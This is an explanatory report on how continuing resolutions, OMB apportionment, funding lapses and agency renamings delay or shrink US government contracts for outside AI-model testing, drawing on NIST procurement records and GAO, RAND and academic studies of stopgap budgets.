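# How Budget Delays and Reorganizations Disrupt Government Contracts for AI Testing

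## Who pays for government AI testing, and how does money reach an outside evaluator?

Governments test advanced AI models to learn what the models can do, whether they could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and how well their safeguards work. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a national institute for this work. Taxpayers fund both institutes, which rely partly on outside evaluators. These are companies, nonprofits and laboratories that write test questions, supply specialist knowledge or run tests. In the United States, money passes through several government bodies before an office may sign a contract, so a supplier can spend months on a bid before the government has committed any money to it.

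### The two institutes

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the Trump administration first intended to use the name in that headline, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead. Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, told the agency's advisory committee that the center would stay inside NIST, and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that it would keep testing models. The name changed again after President Trump issued an order on September 29, 2026, replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White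 House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which carries the institute's new name, lists its duties, including unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and assessments of foreign systems for back doors and other hidden behavior. CAISSI also has a part in the administration's plan for testing frontier models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

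The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests for much the same dangers and also pays outside specialists through contracts and research grants. Its money comes from the department's budget, which Parliament approves for each year from April 1 to March 31. Parliament also approves an advance to cover the first months of each year, so British departments, unlike American agencies, do not normally risk starting a year without legal authority to spend.

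Neither institute could easily keep all the necessary skills on its own payroll. In one market-research notice on chemical and biological testing, NIST listed the kinds of help a model might give a weapon-maker, including step-by-step laboratory instructions and the "tacit knowledge" that people normally gain through laboratory work. Judging whether a model's answer would work takes someone with that experience. In NIST's *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation* (2025), the agency also looked for firms that could write and label test material on subjects from fraud to deception by AI systems, and translate it between any two of 19 languages. For computing, CAISI used NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026) to seek a company that could run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, within a few business days of their release and without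 keeping the test data.

Governments also have a reason to want test questions that nobody has seen. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, wrote a 600-question chemistry benchmark with the US institute. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), its policy chief said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale has a commercial interest in this claim, but the point is sound, because a public test may have been in a model's training data. The benchmark was written under a cooperative research agreement, which lets a federal laboratory share staff and facilities with a company but not pay it. The steps below cover work that the government buys.

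### From a budget request to a law

NIST opened a competition for chemical and biological tests in April 2025, and public records cover the process from the first notice to funded orders. The budget stages that precede such a purchase are easier to follow in the next fiscal year (FY), FY2026. The US government's fiscal year is its budget year and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY2026 ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026.

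NIST requests money long before the fiscal year in which it will spend it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented in March 2026, shows that NIST planned to send the Commerce Department its FY2028 request while still working out how to spend its FY2026 money. Commerce adjusts the request and passes it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which adjusts it again before the President sends a budget to Congress. Officials at any of these stages can cut a testing program. The supplier has no promise at this point and has probably not heard of the plan, since a purchase of a few million dollars is too small for its own line in NIST's budget summary.

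Congress can provide more or less than the President requests. For FY2026, the President requested $707.2 million for NIST's own research programs and Congress enacted $843.9 million, according to Gates and Szakal. Congress provides the money through an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit public money for a stated purpose and period. The FY2026 law put $1,249.2 million into NIST's main research account, including $405.3 million that Congress had marked for outside projects. Congress can stop a purchase by providing no money for it, and the President can veto the bill. An agency may not sign a contract without an appropriation, because the Antideficiency Act, as Protect Democracy summarizes it, forbids federal employees to commit money before Congress has provided it or to commit more than Congress has provided.

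Congress often has not passed annual appropriations by October 1. It may then pass a continuing resolution (CR), a stopgap law that usually funds agencies at about the previous year's rate. In an example from OMB's *Section 123—Apportionments Under Continuing Resolutions* (2025), an account has an annual rate of $20 million and the CR runs from October 1 to December 15. That is 76 days, or 20.82 percent of the year, so the agency ordinarily gets $4.164 million. During a CR, OMB tells agencies to operate "at a minimal level," and the CR normally forbids them to start activities that had no funding or authority the year before.

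If Congress passes neither a regular appropriation nor a CR, funding lapses, which is commonly called a shutdown. One lasted from October 1 to November 12, 2025. A company waiting for its first contract has no claim on the government under a CR or during a shutdown.

### Release by the White House budget office

After an appropriation is signed, OMB must apportion the money, dividing it by period, program or both, before NIST's contracting office can use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Reporting on Apportionments* (2025) explains that the original purpose was to keep agencies from spending a year's money too early. An apportionment is legally binding, and an official who commits more than it allows violates the Antideficiency Act.

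While an agency waits for its first apportionment under a new full-year law, it automatically receives part of the year's money. OMB's *Section 120—Apportionment Process* (2025), part of the circular that agencies follow in carrying out their budgets, caps this at 30 days' worth, or 8.22 percent of the year's total, and limits it to salaries and expenses, emergencies that threaten life or property, and payments the law already requires. OMB narrowed the rule to those uses in 2025 and ended the automatic renewal after 30 days.

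NIST was subject to this rule in early 2026. On February 21, OMB (2026) released 15 more days of money for the research account by letter, "using the same methodology". It added another 15 days on March 6, and on March 20 it extended the arrangement to April 10, the day it approved the release for the full year. If the letters kept the rule's limits on what the money was for, as well as its method of calculating the amount, a brand-new testing contract had a weak claim on NIST's funds for those seven weeks. This is an inference, since OMB named neither the institute nor any contract in the letters.

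The full-year schedule, OMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*, made about $908 million available by quarter, with roughly a tenth of it held for the last three months of the year. OMB could have been much more restrictive, because it can attach footnotes with legal force. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that some footnotes hold money back until the agency takes a particular step. Protect Democracy's *Flagging anomalous apportionments* (2026) describes others that let agencies "keep the lights on and pay employees" but not sign new contracts. The group criticizes the practice and admits that the software it uses to find such cases can make mistakes, but anyone can check the public wording of individual footnotes.

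One such condition is the spend plan, an agency's account of how it will divide its appropriation. OMB's *Research and Related Activities*, a release for the National Science Foundation, required a breakdown of activities, milestones and expected contracts. Until OMB received it, the foundation could pay only its staff and whatever the law already required. In a later version, OMB removed that restriction and asked only for the plan within 15 days. NIST's calendar also includes a period after the law's signing for executive review of its FY2026 spend plan. But OMB put no spend-plan footnote on the April release, so from then on the plan was not a legal condition of that release. NIST's managers could still leave a testing project out of the plan.

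OMB keeps some control over the money after releasing it, and at this stage the supplier has received none of it. OMB's *Section 112—Deferrals and Presidential Proposals to Rescind or Cancel Funds* (2025) describes deferrals, in which the executive branch withholds or delays the use of funds, and rescissions, in which Congress takes back by law what it had provided. OMB can also set aside funds that last more than one year for use in future years, a practice that Lawfare dates to 2003.

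### From a public notice to a payment

A supplier usually first gets involved through a sources sought notice, in which an agency asks who might be able to do a job. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeking Sources to Develop AI Risk Assessment Tools* reported that NIST published one for the chemical and biological tests while the institute was still called AISI. These notices don't commit the government to anything, so NIST can drop a project at this stage without further action. In its 2025 notice on test datasets, NIST told companies that it would not pay for their responses and might not acknowledge them.

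Next comes the solicitation, the formal invitation to bid. NIST's published record shows that it posted this one on April 2, 2025, with a final deadline of June 17. It amended the documents four times in between, and the last amendment changed the description of the work, so bidders had to keep up with the changes. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) also warned them that the agency had not yet secured the approvals it needed under the administration's cost-cutting order, could cancel if it did not get them, and would not cover anyone's bidding costs. A purchase can therefore fail at this stage because the contracting office changes its mind or because an approving official elsewhere in Commerce withholds consent.

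The approvals evidently came. On August 14, 58 days after the deadline, NIST made awards to Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science, with a ceiling of $3 million and a first period of one year. Each recipient got a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms for any later orders. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Basic ordering agreements* (2026), such an agreement "is not a contract", and the government may not imply in it that orders will follow. Before placing an order, the contracting officer must again seek competition and obtain approvals as if the agreement did not exist.

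NIST commits money to an evaluator only when it issues a funded order and the order becomes binding. This legal commitment of appropriated money is called an obligation. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a commercial record of federal awards, lists $331,800 in obligations to SecureBio under an agreement with a $3 million ceiling. SecureBio could count on only the $331,800, because NIST might never place orders for the rest.

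Agencies normally pay after delivery. According to GAO's *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), an agency can pay in advance, but ordinarily only when it already has an obligation to the payee, and never more than the amount of that obligation. NIST can refuse work that falls short of the order. It can also end an order for its own convenience, but it then owes the supplier for the work already done.

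### Delayed, reduced, canceled or never attempted

People in the field tend to say a contract was "hit" by a shutdown or a reorganization, which can mean four different things.

A purchase is delayed when it goes ahead later than the agency planned, so identifying a delay requires a planned date. In its model-hosting notice, NIST accepted answers until March 16, 2026, and expected to request quotations by the end of that month and make an award by the end of June. An award in August would therefore be at least a month late. Budget problems would not necessarily be the cause, because allowing only two weeks between market research and a request for quotations was optimistic whatever the budget situation.

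A purchase is reduced when the agency buys less than it planned, such as fewer tasks, a shorter term, or a smaller order. SecureBio's figures do not show a reduction, because a ceiling is only a limit and NIST never committed to reaching it. An earlier plan or order for a larger amount would be evidence of a cut.

Cancellation here means that NIST withdrew a solicitation, or ended an agreement or order, after making it public. If NIST withdraws a solicitation, bidders bear their own costs, as NIST warned them in 2025. If it ends a funded order, the supplier has a claim to some payment.

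Purchases that officials never attempted are the hardest to find. An official who expects no money until April may never write a notice, which leaves no missed deadline or bidder complaint to trace. When no solicitation follows a sources sought notice, the agency may have dropped the purchase or bought the services another way. NIST asked companies answering its notices to list existing government contracts through which it could order the same services, so it may have used one of those instead of opening a new competition.

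## When does a continuing resolution stop a new evaluation contract?

Under a CR, an agency may lack the authority to begin work on an evaluation contract, or it may have the authority but too little money. A CR restricts new projects and activities, so an agency may still sign its first contract with a supplier for work that it already had funding to do. Government vendors often confuse the lack of authority with the lack of money and say, incorrectly as a matter of law, that agencies can't sign new contracts under a CR. The US institute already has a testing program, so for most of its purchases the shortage of money is likely to be the bigger obstacle.

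### The ban on new starts

The CR in force in early December 2026 is typical. It became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and runs through December 11. Section 104, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), bars agencies from using the CR's money to "initiate or resume any project or activity" that had no "appropriations, funds, or other authority" in FY2026. An activity banned this way is called a new start.

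The sentence is boilerplate. It appears in the CR of November 2025 (official text at GovInfo, 2026), with FY2025 as the reference year, and in Congress' *Making continuing appropriations for the fiscal year 2005* (2004), which NIST posted on its website. The reason for it has also stayed the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Interim Continuing Resolutions (CRs)* explains that Congress wants to keep the final decision on each year's funding for itself. If an agency launched a program in October, it could already have staff and signed contracts by the time Congress voted on whether to pay for them.

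Section 104 doesn't mention contracts, and it doesn't define "project or activity" for civilian agencies. OMB's *Apportionments Under Continuing Resolutions* (2025) offers some guidance. In the part of a CR that provides the money, the phrase usually means the total for an account, but in the new-start ban it means the specific activity. OMB also says that if an agency had authority for an activity the year before but didn't begin it, beginning it now is not a new start. To buy a service under a CR, NIST therefore needs to have been allowed to buy it last year, whether or not it did.

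Agencies sometimes read these provisions too strictly. GAO, Congress's audit office, ruled on one such case in *Decision Concerning Defense Security Assistance Agency's Authority To Obligate Funds* (1987). The agency ran a fund that bought military equipment ahead of foreign orders. Congress had approved $325 million for the fund in FY1985, and the first CR for FY1986 continued FY1985 programs. The agency's general counsel concluded that the approval had lapsed and the fund could commit nothing until Congress renewed it by name. GAO called this an "overly restrictive reading" and said the agency could commit the money and should do so.

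That dispute was about an old spending limit, so the decision doesn't settle how narrowly to define an activity. GAO did treat the whole fund as one "project or activity", which favors a broad definition. The agency asked its question in August 1986 and got its answer in May 1987, long after the CR had expired. An evaluator who loses an order to an overcautious legal opinion is unlikely to get that opinion corrected in time.

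Section 102 sets stricter terms for the Defense Department. The department may not raise production rates or start producing items that had no production funding before. It also may not begin, resume or continue a project that lacked funding the year before. Congress defines "project" here to include units as small as a subprogram within a program element (the unit in which the department budgets for research). A new line for AI evaluation in the department's research budget could therefore be a new start even if another office there had tested models for years.

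Section 102 applies only to money for the Defense Department, but news coverage can make this unclear. Under a heading about defense spending, GovCon Wire writes that "agencies" cannot begin or continue a program element that lacked funds, and a company bidding on civilian work could easily take that to include NIST.

### Renewals, first contracts and new mandates

A renewed order is the easiest case. The new-start ban would not stop NIST from ordering another round of chemical and biological test questions in the autumn of 2026 under its August 2025 agreements, because AI testing was already part of its work in FY2026. The size of the order could still be a problem, because Section 110 of the CR requires agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" that keeps existing activities going. The section sets no figure, but an order about as large as last year's would fit that requirement,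 while one three times as large would be hard to defend.

A first contract inside an existing program takes more judgment. NIST planned to choose a company to host open-weight models by the end of June 2026. If the award had slipped to October, the contract, and perhaps the supplier, would be new, but testing models would not be. Whether the purchase counts as a new start would then depend on how the agency's lawyers describe the activity. They could call it "testing AI models," which is clearly existing work, or "running a commercial hosting service for open-weight models," which sounds like something NIST had never done. The broader description seems better because hosting is only a means of testing, and OMB does not count an activity as new merely because the agency had not yet carried it out. Still, a contracting officer who would rather not argue the point can wait for the full-year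 appropriations law, and outsiders could not tell that delay from one the law required.

The ban matters most for a newly mandated program. If Congress passed a law in November 2026 ordering NIST to certify advanced models before their release, NIST could not use CR money to begin, however much it had in the account, because it lacked that authority in FY2026. It would need an exception or a full-year appropriation. If Congress instead passed the law in July 2026, the authority would have existed in FY2026, and NIST could argue that the program was not a new start even though it had spent nothing on it.

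A presidential order cannot appropriate money, so the administration's plan to test frontier models before release can go ahead under a continuing resolution only if it fits within what NIST already had the authority and money to do in FY2026. Tests like those NIST already runs probably fit, but a power to hold back a release probably does not.

### How much money arrives

Section 101 of the continuing resolution (CR) funds agencies at the rate in their FY2026 appropriations laws, and OMB releases the money in proportion to the share of the year the CR covers. The current CR runs from October 1 to December 11, which is 72 days, or 19.73 percent of the year.

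Suppose a testing center has $10 million a year, spends $6 million of it on staff, and wants to place a $2.1 million order in October. Its share of the annual funding through December 11 is about $1.97 million, which would not cover the order even before payroll. After payroll, the center has about $790,000 left.

Extending a CR makes more money available only gradually. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that another CR was the most likely outcome. The administration had reportedly suggested that it end on March 31, and some Democrats preferred February. The table applies the daily formula to the example.

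| CR runs through | Share of the year | Released to the center | Left after payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2026 | 19.73% | $1.97 million | $0.79 million |
| February 28, 2027 | 41.37% | $4.14 million | $1.65 million |
| March 31, 2027 | 49.87% | $4.99 million | $1.99 million |

Even if it bought nothing else, the center would still be about $105,000 short halfway through the year. It couldn't afford the order until about April 10 under the CR, unless Congress passed a full-year law sooner. It could instead divide the work and pay for a first stage of up to $790,000 in the autumn, which would also fit the instruction to take limited funding actions. Dividing the work is practical for a benchmark written one subject at a time, but not for a laboratory study with high setup costs.

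Now suppose the President has asked Congress to raise the center's budget by $18 million, to $28 million. The center can't spend the increase until Congress enacts it, because the CR sets funding at the previous year's rate. If Congress enacts it in the spring, the center has only the rest of the fiscal year to hire staff, run a competition and sign the contract. The Congressional Research Service says only that an agency in this position might or might not be able to catch up with its plans.

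The CR also favors staff over purchases. Section 112 lets OMB release payroll money faster than the daily rate to avoid furloughs, but only after the agency has taken all necessary steps to "reduce or defer non-personnel-related administrative expenses." NIST could argue that a testing contract is program work, not an administrative expense, but a manager worried about payroll may not want to rely on that argument.

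When an agency places an order under a CR, it later charges the cost to its regular appropriation for the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). If the center places a $700,000 order in November and its full-year budget turns out to be $10 million, it has $9.3 million for everything else.

### What NIST can move around

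The example assumes that the center has its own budget account, which the US institute does not. OMB makes the automatic release to a whole account, as a single sum. A 72-day share of the $1,249.2 million in NIST's research account is about $246 million. Much of that may be unavailable, because the account includes $405.3 million for outside projects, and OMB says that Congress's conditions on such money stay in force during a CR. Without the money for outside projects, the share is still about $166 million, and a $2.1 million order is just over one percent of that.

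NIST could therefore pay for the whole order in October by giving the testing center more of its annual budget early and asking other programs to wait. OMB's *Apportionment of the Continuing Resolution(s) for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) even gives an agency discretion to fund a program from the account total during the CR when one chamber's bill would give that program nothing for the coming year. So when NIST tells an evaluator that the CR has left no money for an order, NIST may have chosen to fund its other programs first. That choice may well be reasonable, since the other laboratories have contracts too. Spending a program's own share early only changes the timing, but moving money permanently from one program to another may require notice to Congress.

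NIST has reasons to be careful. For FY2027, Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* lists a presidential request of $729.2 million for the research account and a House committee figure of $1 billion, both well below the FY2026 level that the CR continues. If an agency commits more during a CR than Congress later provides, OMB tells it to do everything possible to bring the total down, including canceling services it has ordered but not yet received, so an evaluator could lose the rest of a half-finished order. The risk to the account as a whole is remote in December, because $246 million is only a third of even the lowest proposal, but it grows if CRs continue into the summer. A single program can lose its CR funding much sooner, because section 106 ends that funding as soon as Congress enacts a full-year law that makes no provision for the program.

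### Money from earlier years

Some agencies receive money that lasts two years, so in October they can still use what Congress gave them the previous autumn. The money in NIST's research account does not expire, so NIST can carry over what it has not committed by September 30. A March 2026 OMB letter identifies the account as 013-X-0500, where the X marks money with no expiration date. OMB's April schedule for the account uses the same code and leaves the fields for beginning and ending years blank.

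The amounts can be large compared with a testing contract. In one schedule, OMB recorded $145.7 million in unspent discretionary money brought into the account on October 1. In another, it estimated $63.4 million. The second schedule made $31.5 million available in the first quarter of the year and only $500,000 in each later quarter, roughly the pattern an office would want if it expected a CR in the autumn. The schedules don't show how much of the money was for AI testing, and much of it could have been meant for equipment or grants that NIST had already planned.

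Carried-over money has another advantage. The new-start ban in section 104 covers funds that the CR provides, and balances from an earlier full-year law are not CR funds. On a plain reading, NIST could therefore use those balances even for an activity that section 104 would otherwise block, as long as the earlier law permitted that use. NIST's lawyers might read the ban more cautiously, as lawyers did in the 1986 case.

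The White House also has some control over money left from earlier years. The Congressional Research Service notes that OMB must release no-year funds again at the start of every fiscal year, so NIST can't automatically use the balance in its account. OMB can instead hold the money for a later year. According to Lawfare, the Justice Department relied on the Antideficiency Act to defend this practice in federal court in July 2025.

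NIST gets some money from outside its annual appropriation. OMB recorded a $5.7 million transfer to the research account for a project called "Pioneering AI Safety for a Smarter Future". The money dated from a 2021 law and came through the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration uses to pay for technology projects at other agencies. The transfer is almost three times what the $10 million center in the example gets from a 72-day CR. An evaluation order charged to it would not have depended on whether Congress had passed that year's budget. But a one-time transfer runs out, so an office that starts a project with it still has to find regular funding to continue.

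### Exceptions

Congress can write exceptions into a CR, which budget staff call anomalies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), the committee's text of the current CR, has dozens of special provisions. Some lift the new-start ban, as for the Treasury Department's hosting of a G7 finance summit. Others let OMB release money faster than the daily rate. An exception can be as narrow as one contract, such as the provision that lets the Energy Department spend enough to avoid terminating a construction contract at Los Alamos. NIST has no exception, although two other parts of the Commerce Department can get money faster: the Census Bureau, for its 2030 preparations, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, to keep satellite launches on schedule.

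The center in the example would need a different exception for each of its problems. Permission to spend faster would cover the $2.1 million order, since the center's annual rate is already high enough. The center would need a higher rate to use any of the $28 million, and relief from section 104 for a newly mandated program. OMB asks agencies for proposed exceptions at least three months before the fiscal year begins and may want answers within a week. When a CR is due to expire in the autumn or early winter, OMB asks again about a month ahead and may allow as little as 24 hours to respond.

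Trapnell reports that the White House has sent Congress a list of priorities for the next CR that includes defense, the Golden Dome missile defense program and wildfire suppression. A $2 million testing order is small by comparison, but it might be included as part of a larger request for AI testing, particularly now that the administration wants to test frontier models before release.

An agency can also ask OMB for more than its automatic share. OMB grants this only "in extraordinary circumstances", such as spending that is regularly higher at one time of year, or a danger to life or federal property. It rules out requests from agencies that would merely prefer to sign full-year contracts in the autumn. A young testing program could qualify if it began late in the previous year, because its part-year funding may be too small a basis for a full year.

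OMB has sometimes chosen to be more flexible. Under the November 2025 CR, OMB and the Defense Department agreed on amounts that differed from the automatic share for some of the department's accounts, to bring the amounts closer to the appropriations they expected (OMB 2025). The department therefore had more room than most agencies in how much it could spend, even though it faced the strictest rules on what it could start.

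### Conditional awards and contracts that cross October 1

A CR doesn't prevent NIST from writing a solicitation, answering questions or scoring bids, if the activity itself is allowed. NIST can also make an award that depends on money arriving later. The Federal Acquisition Regulation provides a clause for contracts that an agency awards before it has the new fiscal year's funds to pay for them. Under this clause, the government owes nothing until the money is available and the contracting officer confirms this in writing.

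An unfunded award is useful to the agency because the months of competition are over by the time Congress acts. The evaluator benefits much less, because it has to keep specialists available with no right to payment and starts early at its own risk. A large consulting firm can put those specialists on other work for a few months. That is harder for a small nonprofit with one biosecurity team, which might reasonably prefer no award to an unfunded one.

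Contracts signed before October 1 are much safer. Federal law lets an agency use one year's money to buy up to 12 months of a continuing service, such as model hosting, as long as the service begins in that year. For a single finished product, such as a benchmark, the agency normally charges the whole price to the year in which it signs the contract. An order that NIST signs and fully funds in September can therefore continue through the CR without new money. NIST has even more freedom if it pays from its research account, because that money does not expire.

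Problems arise with orders that an agency funds in stages. The evaluator may have a signed three-year agreement but money for only the first six months. When the next stage falls due in November, the agency needs CR money or an older balance to pay for it. In August, the evaluator needs to know how much of the order the agency has funded, because the order's ceiling doesn't guarantee money in the autumn.

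### Full-year CRs and lapses

Unlike a short-term CR, a full-year CR lasts until September 30 and replaces the regular appropriation, so the agency knows its total for the year. OMB releases the money through the same process it uses for a regular appropriation and does not apply the daily formula. The center in the example would get $10 million for the year and could place its $2.1 million order once OMB approved the release. It could not use the $28 million it requested unless Congress had written in a higher figure. Whether an activity that was new that year could begin would depend on the wording of the act.

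Full-year CRs also prolong old funding decisions. Congress funded FY2025 with one, mostly at FY2024 levels, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the November 2025 CR then continued the FY2025 rates. In the winter of 2025–26, agencies were still working mainly from amounts Congress had set for FY2024. AI testing changed a great deal in that time, and those amounts may have had little to do with a growing program's needs.

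An agency in a lapse has no new money. Congress funds agencies through separate laws, so a lapse can affect some agencies and not others. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations Watch* lists a partial lapse from January 31 to February 3, 2026. NIST will be in a lapse again if Congress passes no further funding for it by December 11.

An agency cannot prepare for this by saving its CR money. OMB says that any money an agency has not committed when a CR runs out becomes unavailable during the lapse, even in accounts whose money normally never expires. The center in the example has a small budget under the CR and none the day after it ends, so a contracting officer with an order ready to sign on December 10 has a good reason to sign it that day.

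During a shutdown, an evaluator can legally continue work under an order that the agency has already funded, but may need a federal employee to accept a delivery or open a secure room, and that employee may be furloughed. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies suspended contracts during the shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, and many contractor employees were furloughed or laid off.

When Congress ended the 2025 funding lapse, it made the new CR retroactive to October 1. If OMB also counted NIST's share from that date, NIST received about a third of its annual amount to use by January 30. Some of that went to back pay. In late November, an office could still have had more money for contracts than at the start of an ordinary CR, but much less time to sign them. Congress approved commitments that agencies had made during the lapse only if they were made to protect life and property,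 to shut down in an orderly way, or under some other legal authority.

OMB's rule on expired CR money doesn't cover balances from earlier full-year laws, so an agency can in principle use those balances during a lapse if OMB has released them. OMB's April 2026 schedule for NIST's research account dates the previous approved release to September 29, 2025. Congress had not provided any FY2026 money by then, so that release was probably for money carried over from earlier years. NIST ordered evaluation work during the lapse that began two days later, and it may have used carried-over money to fund the order.

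## How much do stopgap budgets delay and distort federal contracting?

The best evidence on how much continuing resolutions (CRs) slow federal purchasing comes from the Defense Department. Its research money clearly goes out later in years with long CRs. The evidence that CRs delay a typical contract or raise its price is weaker, and none of the studies covers AI testing.

### What program managers report

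GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026) surveyed 90 defense acquisition programs about how continuing resolutions had affected their costs, schedules and contract awards from FY2022 through FY2024. Of the 74 that answered, 36 (49 percent) reported schedule effects, such as late contract awards or late deliveries. Twenty-two reported financial effects, and 17 of those also reported schedule effects. The other 33 programs (45 percent) reported little or no effect.

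These shares can't be generalized to the whole department. GAO chose the 90 programs from thousands for their large budgets or big changes in funding. A program that expects a big increase is the kind a CR hurts most. GAO ran the survey from March to May 2024, as the department was coming out of nearly six months of CRs. The questions were open-ended and analysts sorted the answers into categories afterwards, so an award a week late and an award a year late could both count as a schedule effect. GAO acknowledges that in many cases the available data don't allow a precise measure.

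Self-reports can also overstate or understate the delay a CR causes. A manager may blame Congress for a contract that was late because the requirements were vague or the lawyers were slow. But managers who expect a CR also plan around it, which can hide the delay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Spending Under an Interim Continuing Resolution* (2019), many defense managers schedule as few contract actions as they can for the first quarter, and the department's acquisition school teaches them to treat late appropriations as the norm. A manager who planned an award for April because of an expected CR, and signed it in April, could truthfully report no delay.

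RAND's *Operating Under a Continuing Resolution* compared planned and actual award dates and unit costs for 151 procurement awards from FY2013 to FY2015, all years with long CRs. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, awards planned for a CR period were not significantly more likely to be late than awards planned for after the full-year law, and neither the length of delays nor cost growth differed significantly. About the same share of 48 awards from FY1999, when the CR lasted only three weeks, were late, but their delays were shorter and, surprisingly, their unit costs rose more.

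RAND cautioned that its tests could not rule out harm from continuing resolutions. The tests also measured lateness against the planned date, so they would miss any delay managers had built into their plans.

### When agencies commit the money

GAO used records of actual spending from FY2013 to FY2023 to compare years in which defense CRs lasted three months or less with years in which they lasted longer. For each appropriation, the table gives the percentage that the department committed in each quarter of the first year. The rows add up to less than 100 because the department has two or three years to commit this money.

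| Account and length of CR | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, short CR | 12 | 29 | 23 | 20 |
| Research, long CR | 13 | 18 | 23 | 27 |
| Procurement, short CR | 9 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Procurement, long CR | 10 | 14 | 18 | 25 |

First-quarter commitments were almost the same in years with short and long CRs, because the department was under a CR for most of that quarter in both. Low autumn spending, which GAO's *Defense Budget* (2021) also found, is therefore weak evidence on its own that CRs cause delays. Between January and March, research accounts committed 29 percent of their money in short-CR years and 18 percent in long-CR years. By September the totals were 84 and 81 percent, so long CRs seem mainly to have moved research commitments from winter to summer.

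*Assessing the Impact of Continuing Resolutions (CRs) on DoD Contract Obligation Rates* (Antón and Buettner, 2024) found a similar pattern in monthly contract totals from FY2011 to FY2023. DoD generally committed money faster in the few months after a full budget passed, and it committed less during CRs in some research categories.

GAO also ran regressions on nearly 7,000 observations of individual budget lines for each type of account. By the end of April, the average procurement line in a short-CR year had committed 14.6 percentage points more of its eventual total than in a long-CR year. For research lines, the difference was 12.2 points. The gaps are large, but the data cover only about ten years, and each year has one CR length. The regressions can't fully separate the effect of CR length from the effects of any changes in the department's priorities or less mature programs in the long-CR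 years, so GAO doesn't treat the estimates as proof of cause.

These findings also don't show what would happen without continuing resolutions (CRs). The Defense Department avoided a CR in only one of the years studied, FY2019, and by GAO's corrected count it has operated under one in 37 of the last 49 years.

GAO found no reliable difference for operations and maintenance accounts, which fund day-to-day activities. Government-wide contract spending also seems to hold up fairly well. Bloomberg Government's *Long-Term Stopgap Funding Reined in 40% of Federal Procurement* (2024) calculated that in years when CRs last more than 150 days, agencies spend about 40 percent of their annual contract dollars under them. That is not far below an even pace, since 150 days is 41 percent of a year. Much of the money presumably goes to work that continues from year to year, while new research projects wait.

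### Small purchases

A testing order is much smaller than a weapons contract and closer in size to the purchases studied in *Measuring the Effects of Federal Budget Dysfunction* (Brien, Letterle and Kantner, 2022). The researchers examined a random sample of 1,074 Marine Corps purchase requests from FY2016 to FY2019, each under $250,000. Defense had CRs in the first three of those years but not in FY2019, which makes FY2019 a rough comparison year.

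Marines filed about five of the sampled requests in an average week. During a continuing resolution, they filed just over two fewer per week, after the researchers adjusted for fiscal year and quarter. That is a drop of more than 40 percent at the first step of a purchase, before a contracting officer has accepted the request. Some offices probably filed the same requests later and others did without, but the weekly counts don't distinguish between the two.

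After adjusting for the time of year, Brien and colleagues could not detect an effect of CRs on how long service requests took to approve. Approval took an average of 101 days under a CR and 65 days under a full-year budget, but requests filed early in the fiscal year take longer anyway.

The size of requests is more relevant to AI evaluation, because outside evaluators mostly sell services. The average service request was $57,544 under a full-year budget and $39,281 under a CR, while the average request for goods rose from $31,618 to $45,917. After seasonal adjustment, the drop in the average service request was no longer statistically significant on its own, but service requests still shrank relative to requests for goods. The researchers suggest that offices keep service contracts small because they may have to redo them each time Congress extends the CR.

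### The rush in September

Most agencies lose any annual money they have not committed by September 30. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney 2013) examined 14.6 million federal purchases made from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the fiscal year accounted for 8.7 percent of the spending, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks.

Their explanation doesn't require a CR. They model an agency with a fixed budget for two halves of a year. Spending an amount x in either half has value αv(x), where α is how useful spending turns out to be in that half and v(x) rises more slowly with each extra dollar. In the first half the agency knows the current α but not the next one, so it saves some money in case a greater need arises. In the second half it spends everything left, because it gets no benefit from returning money to the Treasury.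 Spending is wasteful if the value of the last dollar, αv′(x), is lower than λ, the cost to society of providing that dollar. In the model, spending is higher in the second half and its average quality is lower.

Liebman and Mahoney tested the prediction about quality on 686 major information technology projects worth $130 billion. Agencies rated these projects on an index that combined their chief information officers' judgment with data on cost and timeliness. Projects begun in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating. Because these figures compare odds, they don't mean that two to six times as many projects did badly. Liebman and Mahoney again reported substantially lower ratings for year-end projects in the version published in 2017.

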